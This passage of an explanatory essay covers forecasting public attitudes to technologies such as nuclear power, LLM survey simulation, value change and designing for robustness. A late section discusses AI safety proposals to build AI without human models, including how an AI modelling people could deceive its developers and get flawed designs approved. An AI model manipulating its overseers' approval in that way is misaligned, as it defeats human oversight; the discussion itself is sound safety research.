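|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share as today | 10 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Always 50 percent | 14 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Over ten years, always guessing 50% would have been more accurate in both countries than relying on the latest poll. A forecaster who expected each five-year change in Sweden to repeat would have missed by 14 points on average, compared with 11 for one who expected no change over the same years.

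The no-change forecast was also often wrong about which side would be ahead. In 20 of the 30 ten-year comparisons in Sweden, the side that led at the start was behind at the end. However, these comparisons overlap, and the lead switched sides only three times, in about 2003, 2011 and 2022.

Changes in the wording of the Swedish question account for some of the error. In 2010 the institute asked an old and a new version, and 52 percent supported using nuclear power in the old one, compared with 44 percent in the new one. But the wording has changed little since then, and the average errors for 2010 to 2025 are still 12 points over five years and 15 over ten.

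Guessing that half the public will favour nuclear energy works in Sweden and the United States because opinion there has moved back and forth around the middle. The same guess would fail badly in Austria, where 8 percent were in favour in 2005 and 14 percent in 2008. Holmberg reproduces Eurobarometer results for 25 countries in those two years. Predicting that support would stay at its 2005 level would have missed the 2008 result by 5 points on average, and guessing half would have missed it by 15. Polls are therefore very useful for deciding where to build in the next few years, but much less useful for predicting opinion in a divided country ten years ahead.

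### What designers fear and what they miss

Many designers never see a poll about their invention and rely on their own impression of the public. Some expect more hostility than they find. *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (Marris, 2015) is about synthetic biology, in which researchers design biological parts and organisms for tasks such as making drugs or fuels. In 2009 a British research council listed public perceptions and fears as the field's main threat, because it expected a repeat of the dispute over genetically modified crops. But in a 2013 American poll, 61 percent of adults wanted the research to go ahead with more study of its effects, and 34 percent wanted a ban until its risks were better understood.

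Marris calls the scientists' fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology "synbiophobia-phobia". She adapted the term from one Arie Rip coined to describe nanotechnology researchers, who also worried about a public backlash although the few available surveys showed more appreciation than concern. Critics of Vermont's labels on genetically modified food apparently also overestimated public fear.

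The scientists had some reason to worry, because a third of the population is enough to start a serious campaign. They may have been more mistaken about what people objected to. In 2010 British research councils brought together 129 members of the public for several long discussions of synthetic biology. Participants asked what the research was for, who would gain from it and how scientists knew they were right. According to Marris, officials took this as a request for stricter safety rules and more talk of benefits, and overlooked the complaint that research was not open or accountable enough. A company that acted on the officials' interpretation might make its product safer and still face the same opposition.

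Other designers have expected too little resistance. Robert Shapiro of Monsanto admitted in 1999 that the company had antagonised more people than it had persuaded about modified crops. Austria's government also underestimated its critics when it organised the evenings with experts in 1976. Some synthetic biologists assumed the charity Oxfam would support their plan to make a malaria drug more cheaply in yeast, but Oxfam had already argued that easier access to such drugs would do little good without proper diagnosis.

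Some objections are hard to foresee because they appear only when people use a product. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. During small trials, people felt that the wearer was invading their privacy even when the glasses were not recording. An engineer who thought of privacy as data protection could have secured every recording without foreseeing that people would be uncomfortable sitting opposite a camera.

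These cases show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how often, because abandoned designs never face the public.

### Scenarios and text monitoring

Philosophers and engineers have developed more systematic ways to think about future attitudes. One is the techno-ethical scenario, a story in which a technology and people's morals change each other. The writer describes current moral views, then imagines the disputes the technology could cause, and finally how those disputes might end and what people would believe afterwards. For designers with little time, Van Der Weij and colleagues also suggest reading science fiction.

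Cross-impact balances are a more formal method. Experts choose a set of factors, give each factor a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors. A computer then searches for combinations in which every factor is in the state with the highest total score from the others. Suppose the experts judge that widespread use of voice assistants makes people slightly more worried about privacy (+1), while a strict law on recordings reduces their worry by more (−2). The scores for high worry add up to −1, so the program would reject a future with widespread use, a strict law and high worry as inconsistent. Tristan de Wildt and Vanessa Schweizer have used the method for voice assistants and for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

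The method can reveal combinations that the experts had not thought of, but it does not estimate how likely each one is. It also reproduces the experts' mistakes. If synthetic biologists had scored the factors in 2009, their scores would probably have reflected their exaggerated idea of public fear.

ValueMonitor, a tool from Delft University of Technology, tracks values such as privacy and sustainability in large collections of text. It can detect a value even in documents that never name it. A designer could use it to notice that articles about wind turbines have begun to discuss sleep and health. However, it detects changes only after they appear in writing, and the writers may not be typical of the public.

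Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend all of these methods but report no test of any of them against later events, and no such test seems to exist. Researchers could in principle run one by writing scenarios for several technologies, attaching a probability to each, and comparing them with polls and laws ten years later. Until somebody does this, the methods are best seen as ways to list things that might go wrong.

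### Language models as a substitute for polls

Researchers have tested language models much more thoroughly. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real Americans, including their age, race and politics, and had it answer as those people. Its answers closely matched how they had voted in presidential elections. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, many of which tested whether a message changed opinions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. It was just as high for experiments still unpublished when the model's training ended.

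Later researchers found problems with simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions for 20 groups of Americans. When the model played one person at a time, its answers were far too similar. When they asked it directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer, its estimate was closer to the real survey than the simulated individuals' answers in 77 percent of cases. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that matching individuals better can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate.

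A model's training data may also include the survey it is supposed to predict. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a global survey published in February 2024. Three of the models had training data that ended after that date, so the researchers had to run extra tests to see whether the models had memorised the results.

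*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 250 questions from polls taken in October and early November 2026, after all sixteen of the models it tests had been trained. It expresses accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth 49 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a poll of 49 randomly chosen people. The table gives some of the results and the typical error that each number of respondents implies for a question on which people split 60 to 40.

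| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming every answer is equally popular | 4 | 24 points |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 | 15 points |
| Best model, older surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model, polls taken after training | 49 | 7 points |
| Best model, subgroups of Americans | 27 | 9 points |
| Best model, subgroups, when told the overall result | 163 | 4 points |
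| The same pollster's result from a few weeks earlier | 286 | 3 points |

The weakest model was worth only 7 respondents on the new polls. The models did better on these polls than on the older surveys mainly because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, and on one global collection of questions, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents. A company would therefore get a much less accurate prediction from a model of how Kenyans would receive a new crop than of how Germans would.

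The best model's accuracy also varied widely between questions. In the older surveys, the tenth of questions it predicted worst accounted for half of its total squared error, and a designer cannot tell from the averages whether a question about a new reactor belongs to that tenth. A second model is a poor check, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together predicted opinion as well as a sample of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone.

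Real data helped much more than extra models. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model half of a survey's results, its predictions of the other half rose in worth from about 31 respondents to about 50. But polls lose value quickly as they age. By the same measure, a Swedish poll on nuclear power is worth about 14 respondents after five years and 8 after ten. The original polls had samples of well over a thousand, so nearly all of this loss comes from people changing their minds. Even a model that reproduced today's opinion perfectly would therefore be of little use to a Swedish reactor designer for predicting opinion ten years from now.

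Survey answers are also easier to predict than behaviour. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game in which players chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from each other. Most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. The game has little to do with technology, but the results are a reason to be cautious about using models to predict what people will buy or protest against.

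### Months and decades

AI systems have become good at forecasting events a few months ahead. The forecasting website Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another contest, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

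A company that wants to know whether a parliament will lift a nuclear ban this winter could reasonably consult such a system. The results are weak evidence of how well it would forecast over longer periods. Metaculus's comparisons go back only to 2024, so no bot in them has a five-year record, let alone one covering the sixty years a reactor might run, and nobody could score a sixty-year forecast in time to learn from it.

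Sweden shows how a long-range expectation can fail. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. In 2010, ten reactors were still running, and more Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in the long term than to phase it out. Holmberg and colleagues link the largest changes in opinion to particular events. Support grew as the shock of Chernobyl faded. It rose again when a Social Democratic government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, a decision without majority support even among the party's own voters. Opposition increased after Fukushima, and support surged in 2021 and 2022 when parties on the right campaigned for new reactors. However well a forecaster in 1995 understood Swedish opinion, predicting these changes would also have required foreseeing a tsunami in Japan and the strategy of several Swedish parties.

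A long-range forecast can be accurate for its final year but miss large changes before then, when a reactor also needs public consent. American support for nuclear power was only 4 points higher in 2025 than in 1994, so a forecast of no change would have looked accurate, but support ranged from 44 to 62 percent in between.

Some parts of public opinion are steadier than the overall level of support. In Sweden, men were 26 points more likely than women to want long-term use of nuclear power in 2010, and 27 points more likely in 2025. Over five-year periods, this gap changed by about 4 points on average, while overall support changed by 12. The share of Swedes who wanted to close the reactors very soon has stayed between 4 and 15 percent since 2005 (Holmberg; for recent years, Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman, 2025, *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024*). Most people who favoured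 a phase-out were willing to let the existing reactors wear out first. Public acceptance was therefore fairly predictable for the owner of a running Swedish reactor, but not for a company hoping to build a new one.

Even the traits that predict support for a technology can change over a few decades. For a long time, Swedes' views on nuclear power depended mainly on their concern for the environment and their left-right political position. Nationalist views were only weakly connected with support for nuclear power in the 1990s, but by 2025 they predicted it better than interest in the environment did.

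## Designing for attitudes that may change

Forecasts of public attitudes several decades ahead are too unreliable for an engineer to design for just one. The engineer can instead look for a design that will still be usable if the forecast is wrong. Such a design usually costs more or performs worse at the start, and it is hard to decide how much money or performance to give up.

### Five kinds of value change

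In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, classified the value changes that can affect a technology once people are using it. Values here are beliefs about what is good or desirable, such as safety or privacy. The examples in the table come from Van Der Weij, van de Poel and colleagues.

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability became a value in the 20th century as environmental problems grew |
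| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Health became relevant to wind turbines after studies found that their noise could harm people living nearby |
| Values change in priority | Car designers used to concentrate on protecting drivers and passengers, and now give more weight to cyclists and pedestrians |
| A value changes in meaning | Privacy used to mean mainly a space of one's own, and now means mainly control over personal data |
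| A value changes in specification | The European ban on battery cages turned concern for hens into stricter requirements for hen houses |

The boundaries are not sharp. The car example could also count as a changed specification, if designers always valued safety but now take it to include bystanders. Engineers probably find a changed specification easiest to deal with, because a new law, unlike complaints about turbine noise, usually comes with measurable requirements and a date.

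Some psychologists would object to the idea of a new value. In *Understanding value change* (2022), van de Poel describes Shalom Schwartz's theory, probably the most influential in the psychology of values. Schwartz holds that all people share ten basic values, and that the relative importance of these values can change but no new ones can be added. On that view, sustainability is an old value applied to new problems. The distinction matters little to designers, who have to meet the new demand either way.

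The speed at which attitudes change matters for design. The social scientist Geert Hofstede thought that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found faster changes after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

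Attitudes to a particular technology can change faster than people's values. The share of Swedes who wanted long-term use of nuclear power doubled between 2017 and 2022, far too quickly for generational change to explain. People can keep the same values and still change their minds about reactors, for example because electricity has become expensive, so designers can't assume that public acceptance will be stable just because values are.

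People's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to their views. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes cases in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each thinks everyone else supports it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso have found low support for female genital cutting even though the practice is widespread. A norm like this might collapse quickly once people learned what their neighbours really thought, with no warning to someone who had watched only what people did.

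### Technologies that change the attitudes they meet

A technology can contribute to changes in moral attitudes without being their only cause. Van de Poel shows this with the history of the birth control pill, which became available in the Netherlands in the early 1960s, when conservative sexual morality was still the public norm.

Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and the doctors did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable enough to overcome that objection. Women could also take it for medical reasons and at times unconnected with sex, which made it less taboo than condoms. By 1976, 40 percent of Dutch women were using it. Many people's private views had begun to change before the pill arrived, and the pill made it easier to act on them.

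The pill also seems to have changed a standard by which people judged contraception. The abortion rate hardly changed, though doctors had reason to expect it to fall. Evert Ketting, a Dutch researcher, argues that once people could plan pregnancies, they became less willing to accept unplanned ones, so a larger share of those ended in abortion. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed that attitudes to accidental pregnancy would stay the same would have predicted the wrong abortion rate, even with perfect data on how well the pill worked.

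A new technology can also create a demand that few people had expressed before. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), van de Poel gives the example of explainability, which people began to treat as a value because they could not see how machine-learning systems reached their results.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British researcher David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars. Their design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause.

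Changing a technology later is difficult partly because replacing roads or concrete is expensive, and partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it then resist control.

The same dilemma applies to public attitudes. When construction of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant began in 1972, the builders could still have changed almost anything about it, but there was no national protest movement to tell them what to change. They knew what the opponents thought by 1978, but by then the plant was finished.

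Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs Collingridge identified that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Mistakes cost more with large units, even though such units may produce things more cheaply. A company that builds ten small plants one after another can stop after the third, whereas the owner of a single large one has to finish it or write it off.

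Planners can also make a large system look better than it is. Collingridge described how energy companies expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers then get used to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Each round makes it harder to switch to smaller plants or to saving energy.

Designers can partly avoid the dilemma by learning from similar technologies before they have experience with their own, and by running small trials, as happened with Google Glass. But a trial with a few hundred volunteers will not show what happens when a political party makes the technology an election issue. Critics have also objected that Collingridge's contrast between early and late decisions is too simple, because developers can work with outsiders throughout the process.

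Collingridge's main advice was to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be wrong. When the control cost was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the project fails.

### Adaptable, flexible and robust designs

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for dealing with value change. An adaptable design is one that people can alter later. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives the example of modular buildings, which owners can rearrange for purposes the architect did not foresee. A design is flexible in use if people can use it in different ways without altering it. A household that starts to care more about saving energy can turn down a manual thermostat, but may not be able to turn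 down a fully automatic one. A robust design stays good enough under several sets of values without alteration.

A wind farm developer could prepare for complaints about noise in any of three ways. It could choose turbines that can be fitted with quieter blades later (adaptability), or ones that can run more slowly at night (flexibility in use). Or it could put the turbines farther from houses from the start and accept less wind (robustness).

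Software is often easy to adapt. According to TU Delft, ride-hailing apps such as Uber turned out to contribute to violence against women, including sexual assault and murder. The companies later added an emergency button and a way to share a trip with trusted contacts, and screened drivers better, all without replacing any cars. They still took a while to do this after the problem was known, so a design that is easy to change helps only if somebody notices the need and has a reason to act. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a diagramming method for tracking such changes from a product's first designs through maintenance.

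Adaptability is also useful only if developers can change the part people object to. Manufacturers can quickly rewrite the sequence in an mRNA vaccine to match a new virus, but someone who objects to mRNA would still object to the new vaccine.

The strategies can conflict. Engineers often make a machine technically robust, or able to keep working under unusual conditions, by sealing it or removing settings that users could get wrong. This makes the machine harder to adapt and less flexible. A sealed nuclear waste repository, for example, needs less care than an open one, but its waste is harder to retrieve.

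Flexibility can cause objections as well as prevent them. Wearers of Google Glass could choose not to record, but the camera still bothered other people. Glasses without a camera would have been less flexible but probably more acceptable.

In *Introduction to Topical Collection* (2024), Alleblas, Melnyk and van de Poel worry most about systems that will serve several generations. They argue that the values designers build into energy systems are hard to change later, which leads to costly overhauls. They suggest that designers aim for openness and modularity as well as present goals such as sustainability. They also mention "value dams", which are features that a group, perhaps a small one, strongly opposes, such as cameras in trains. Removing such a feature early may be a cheap way to make a design more robust.

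To find a robust design, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values and choosing the option with the best average score across them. This could go wrong if acceptability is a constraint. Suppose a design needs a score of at least 50 to get consent. One option scores 100, 100 and 10 under three sets of values, for an average of 70. Another scores 65 under all three. The first has the higher average, but people would refuse it if the third set of values prevailed. It would be safer to discard every option that falls below 50 under any plausible set of values, then compare the averages of the rest.

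### Acceptability as a mathematical constraint

Engineers often write a design problem as a quantity to maximise and conditions to meet. With public acceptability as a moving constraint, the problem looks like this:

> Maximise f(x), subject to a(x, t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T.

The symbol x stands for all the choices that define a design, such as its size, materials and location. The design's performance is f(x), for example the value of the electricity it would produce minus its costs. Time since the start of operation is t, and the planned life ends at T. The margin of acceptability, a(x, t), is how far consent for design x at time t exceeds the minimum it needs, so a negative value means too little consent. The margin depends on t because consent can change, whereas a limit such as the strength of steel would normally need no t. For the Zwentendorf referendum, a could be the percentage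 of yes votes minus 50, which gives −0.47.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict, since no design is certain to keep public consent for decades. The engineer can instead require it only with a chosen probability:

> Maximise f(x), subject to P[a(x, t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ 1 − ε.

P means "the probability that", and ε (epsilon) is the largest chance of losing consent that the decision-maker will tolerate. If ε is 0.05, the design must have at least a 95 percent chance of keeping consent throughout its life. Mathematicians call this kind of requirement a chance constraint.

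Requiring consent "for every t" is much stricter than requiring it in any single year. If the years are independent, a design with a 99 percent chance of keeping consent in each year has only a 67 percent chance of keeping it for all 40 years. To raise that to 95 percent, the yearly chance of losing consent would have to be below about 0.13 percent, or one in 780.

### A worked example

Under a chance constraint, any loss of consent counts as failure. In practice, an owner can sometimes regain consent by paying to change the design. Suppose a company is choosing between three versions of a plant. The numbers are invented and could represent millions of euros over the plant's life. Let p be the probability that the public turns against the original design during that time.

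| Design | Value if attitudes stay the same | Value if attitudes turn | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 40, after a retrofit | 100 − 60p |
| Adaptable | 92 | 72, after a cheaper change | 92 − 20p |
| Robust | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the fixed design it is 100 × (1 − p) + 40 × p, which simplifies to 100 − 60p.

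The fixed and adaptable designs are equally good when 100 − 60p = 92 − 20p, which gives p = 0.20. The adaptable and robust designs are equally good when 92 − 20p = 85, which gives p = 0.35. The company should choose the fixed design if p is below 20 percent, the adaptable design if p is between 20 and 35 percent, and the robust design if p is above 35 percent.

The probability p that public attitudes turn during the plant's life depends strongly on how long the plant is planned to run. If the chance of a turn is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one turn in n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

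| Planned life | Chance of a turn | Fixed | Adaptable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | **97.1** | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 40 years | 33.1% | 80.1 | **85.4** | 85.0 |
| 60 years | 45.3% | 72.8 | 82.9 | **85.0** |

A fixed design is the best choice for lifetimes up to about 22 years, an adaptable design from there to about 43 years, and a robust design beyond that. Given the same public and the same yearly risk that attitudes will change, a company whose product will be on sale for five years can reasonably design for present attitudes, while the builder of a power plant should pay something for protection against a change.

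The chance constraint can lead to a different decision than expected value does. If p is 15 percent, the fixed design has the highest expected value, at 91 against 89 for the adaptable one, but a company that insisted on a 95 percent chance of keeping consent would have to reject the fixed design. Expected value is a reasonable guide for a firm with dozens of products, because its gains and losses will tend to average out. A utility that might go bankrupt if its only plant closed has good reason to be more cautious.

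### Limits of the example

The best design for the 40-year plant depends on the yearly chance that public attitudes turn, which nobody knows well. The fixed design is best if that chance is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and the robust design is best if it is 2 percent. Swedish polls since 1986 contain only one switch from more support for nuclear power to more opposition, in about 2011, and one event is far too few to distinguish between these rates.

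One way to choose a design without knowing p is to compare regret, meaning how far each design falls short of the best choice in hindsight. If attitudes stay the same, the fixed design is best, with the adaptable design 8 short and the robust design 15 short. If attitudes turn, the robust design is best, with the adaptable design 13 short and the fixed design 45 short. The adaptable design therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, at 13. A company that cared only about the worst outcome would choose the robust design, since it never falls below 85. Neither rule uses any evidence about p.

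The example also ignores when public opinion turns against the plant. A plant that loses consent in its last year has already earned nearly all it would have earned. Suppose the loss is proportional to the years remaining, so that a turn halfway through costs the fixed design 30 instead of 60 and the adaptable one 10 instead of 20. If every turn came halfway through, the thresholds would double to 0.40 and 0.70, and the fixed design would be best for the 40-year plant. The proportional assumption probably overstates the effect of timing, because a retrofit costs about the same whenever it happens. But an owner near the end of a plant's life could skip the retrofit and close early.

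Attitudes can also reverse. A German utility that spent heavily on adapting to opposition in 2011 might have regretted it by 2023. If attitudes may change several times, the adaptable design looks better if its owner can undo each modification cheaply, and worse if every modification costs another 20.

The assumption that altering a design will restore consent may be the least realistic. The Austrian referendum did not offer voters a modified reactor. If people turn against the whole technology, the fixed and adaptable designs may both be worthless, and even the robust one may not be robust enough. In that case, the best protection is to spend as little as possible before consent is reasonably secure, or to build in small stages.

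Finally, p is the same for all three designs, although what the company builds could affect how attitudes change. A robust design might annoy fewer people and make a campaign against it less likely, and a technology that people use every day may become more popular as they get used to it. A company could estimate these effects on p only by studying how people responded to similar designs.

### Yielding to error or prejudice

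The numbers in the example measure value to the company. A design that wins consent could still be unjust to people who have little say. Suppose a town will approve a tram line only if it doesn't stop in a district where an unpopular minority lives. An engineer who treats public acceptability as the only constraint besides physics and cost would drop the stop.

People can also demand a change because they are wrong about the facts, as when they feared that thimerosal in vaccines caused autism. A designer who always gives way may reward whoever spreads the most alarming story. Value dams have the same weakness, since a small group may be as determined to keep out a minority as to keep out cameras.

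The usual reply is that somebody must judge ethical acceptability separately. Van de Poel distinguishes describing how values have changed from judging whether the change is good. A change can be moral progress, moral regress or morally neutral, and sometimes nobody knows enough to say. In the mathematical problem, ethical acceptability would be a further constraint that no amount of public support could relax. The tram line without the stop would violate that constraint even if every voter outside the district approved.

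Designers can approach such a judgment by asking why people changed their minds. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so new information or experience can justify changing them. Neighbours who learn that turbine noise disturbs their sleep have a good reason to care more about health when judging wind farms. If people become more hostile to a minority without such a reason, designers may have to plan for that hostility but have no reason to share it.

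Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that emotional responses can draw attention to morally important features of a risk that people would otherwise miss. Fear of a waste site, for example, may be a response to the fact that nobody consulted the residents. But disgust at a group of people can feel just as compelling, so strong emotions are a reason to investigate a risk but don't settle whether it is acceptable.

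Taebi proposes a more systematic method, wide reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their considered judgments about particular cases with general principles and moral theories, and revise whichever seem least defensible until they all fit together. In the tram case, most people would judge that a town should not exclude a disabled neighbour from public transport, which would conflict with their willingness to exclude the minority. They would then have to find a relevant difference between the cases or change their minds. The method treats public opinion as evidence, but not as decisive. However, a group's beliefs can be consistent and still wrong, and two groups may reach different consistent sets of beliefs. Van de Poel leaves open whether experts or a democratic process should make such judgments.

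A project can be ethically sound and still lack public consent. If voters reject a tram line that includes an extra stop, the engineers cannot run it. They can try to persuade the voters, wait, or abandon the line. Dropping the stop to win approval would leave people without transport, so it is harder to justify than a concession that costs only money, such as removing a harmless ingredient, which in itself wrongs nobody.

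## What an AI without knowledge of public attitudes could and could not design

Designing for changing public attitudes always requires some knowledge of how people may react. A wind farm developer who prepares for noise complaints, for example, has to know that neighbours may object to noise. Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately building AI systems without such knowledge.

### The case for leaving people out

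*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. The resulting AI would have no human models, meaning no part that represents what people want, believe or approve of.

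The purpose of keeping an AI ignorant of people is safety, because a system has to predict what people will believe and which mistakes they will overlook in order to deceive them. Hubinger expects a system with no models of human behaviour to be much less able to trick its developers. This does not guarantee safety, since a system that considers only its own subject could still build another model that considers other things. Such a system also could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. Hubinger nevertheless thinks that solving purely technical problems, such as how proteins fold, may be valuable enough to justify building one.

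Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had made a more detailed argument the year before, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine engineers using an advanced AI to design a new city's mass transit system. The engineers first run the AI on data from a made-up city, then on stranger data, and inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

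Kumar and Garrabrant think this should depend partly on whether the AI models people. If it does, its designs may suit the engineers' tastes more than the city's needs, and the inspection cannot reveal this because it relies on those same tastes. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, the fact that a design looks good is stronger evidence that it is good. They compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge better when students have studied the subject than when they have studied past papers.

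Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good, and that engineers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82 percent chance of being good. If the AI knows what impresses engineers and gets them to approve 80 percent of its bad designs, that chance falls to 53 percent.

Leaving out human models only partly removes the problem. When engineers find a flaw, they change the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when people inspect a design, not throughout the AI's own search for one.

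### Stating a task without mentioning people

The main difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant concede is that somebody has to turn what people want into a task that does not refer to people. For example, engineers might ask for a transport network that minimises the average journey time. The fastest network might skip a district with few passengers, so the engineers add a maximum distance from every home to a stop. The next design might meet that limit with stops that wheelchair users cannot reach. People usually leave things they care about out of an explicit objective, and they may notice an omission only when they see the design. A system that modelled people could fill in some of these gaps itself.

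An AI can also learn a good deal about people from the task it is given. A transit system is for human passengers, so its specification has to describe some of their needs. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. They also accept that modelling human thinking may be the best way to do well on some tasks. They do not consider their arguments decisive, and they call for more research on AI without human models alongside the usual research.

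### Systems that come close

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is one of the closest existing examples of an AI without knowledge of public attitudes. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, as they describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). It then practised on millions of problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But a model based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, had translated those problems into Lean. AlphaProof also only proves theorems, so it could not design a reactor.

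Other scientific models are narrow too. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) describes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a specialist with deep knowledge of its own field, and says the promise of one model that reasons across all the natural sciences "remains unfulfilled". More general "AI scientists" can suggest hypotheses and plan experiments, but they use large language models (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*). They have therefore learned from a great deal of text about people.

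No general science-only AI seems to exist, so any account of what one would design is reasoning and not a finding.

### Three technologies and three dates

Suppose three AI systems have only scientific and technical data, the first up to 1970, the second up to 1995 and the third up to 2020. Engineers ask the first for cheap electricity, the second for a potato that resists beetles and the third for a vaccine against a new coronavirus.

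| Data up to | Likely proposal | Drawbacks that the data would show | What people later objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | A large reactor, with sealed burial of its waste | Loss of cooling, radiation doses | Possible catastrophe, sites chosen without consent, waste that nobody could retrieve |
| 1995 | A potato with a bacterial gene and an antibiotic-resistance marker | Beetles evolving resistance, a small chance of the marker spreading to bacteria | A gene from an unrelated species, the marker, company control of seed |
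| 2020 | An mRNA vaccine | Cold storage, unknown length of protection | A new method, feared changes to DNA, pressure to be vaccinated |

In 1970 engineers expected larger reactors to produce cheaper electricity. An AI that compared designs by expected deaths would not have accounted for public dread of a possible catastrophe. It might have estimated how long evacuating Long Island would take, but it could not have foreseen that Suffolk County would refuse to take part in any evacuation plan.

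The 1995 system would have had no reason to avoid bacterial genes, since a gene that works in a potato does so regardless of its source. If engineers had also asked it to stop modified plants from spreading, it might well have proposed sterile seeds. It could not have learned from plant biology that farmers who save their own seed would object.

Not knowing public attitudes would have mattered much less for the vaccine. An mRNA vaccine could be developed quickly, which made it an obvious choice in an emergency, and no change to the vaccine would have satisfied people who objected to mRNA itself or to compulsory vaccination. An AI that foresaw the 2025 funding cuts should probably still have recommended mRNA in 2020, because more people would have died waiting for a slower vaccine.

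Human engineers chose roughly the same designs in all three cases, although they lived among the public. A science-only AI might therefore be at only a small disadvantage when it first proposes a design, but it would be at a larger one afterwards. Potato breeders learned what the market wanted when frozen-chip makers refused their crop. A science-only AI would learn this only if somebody turned the refusal into a technical requirement. But it might find more physical faults than people did, such as the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island, and so prevent some of the accidents that turn the public against a technology.

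The comparison relies on hindsight and includes only technologies that became controversial, so it probably exaggerates how often a science-only AI's designs would meet public opposition. Researchers could test part of the comparison with language models trained only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish models of this kind, mentions a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) finds that models with an early cut-off assign lower probabilities to later events, as they should. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably.

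That paper also describes Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930. The text includes scientific journals and patents, but also newspapers, which are full of public attitudes. A proper test of what an AI could design without knowing public attitudes would need a model trained only on the technical writing of its period, and nobody seems to have built one for 1970 or 1995.

### Two kinds of ignorance

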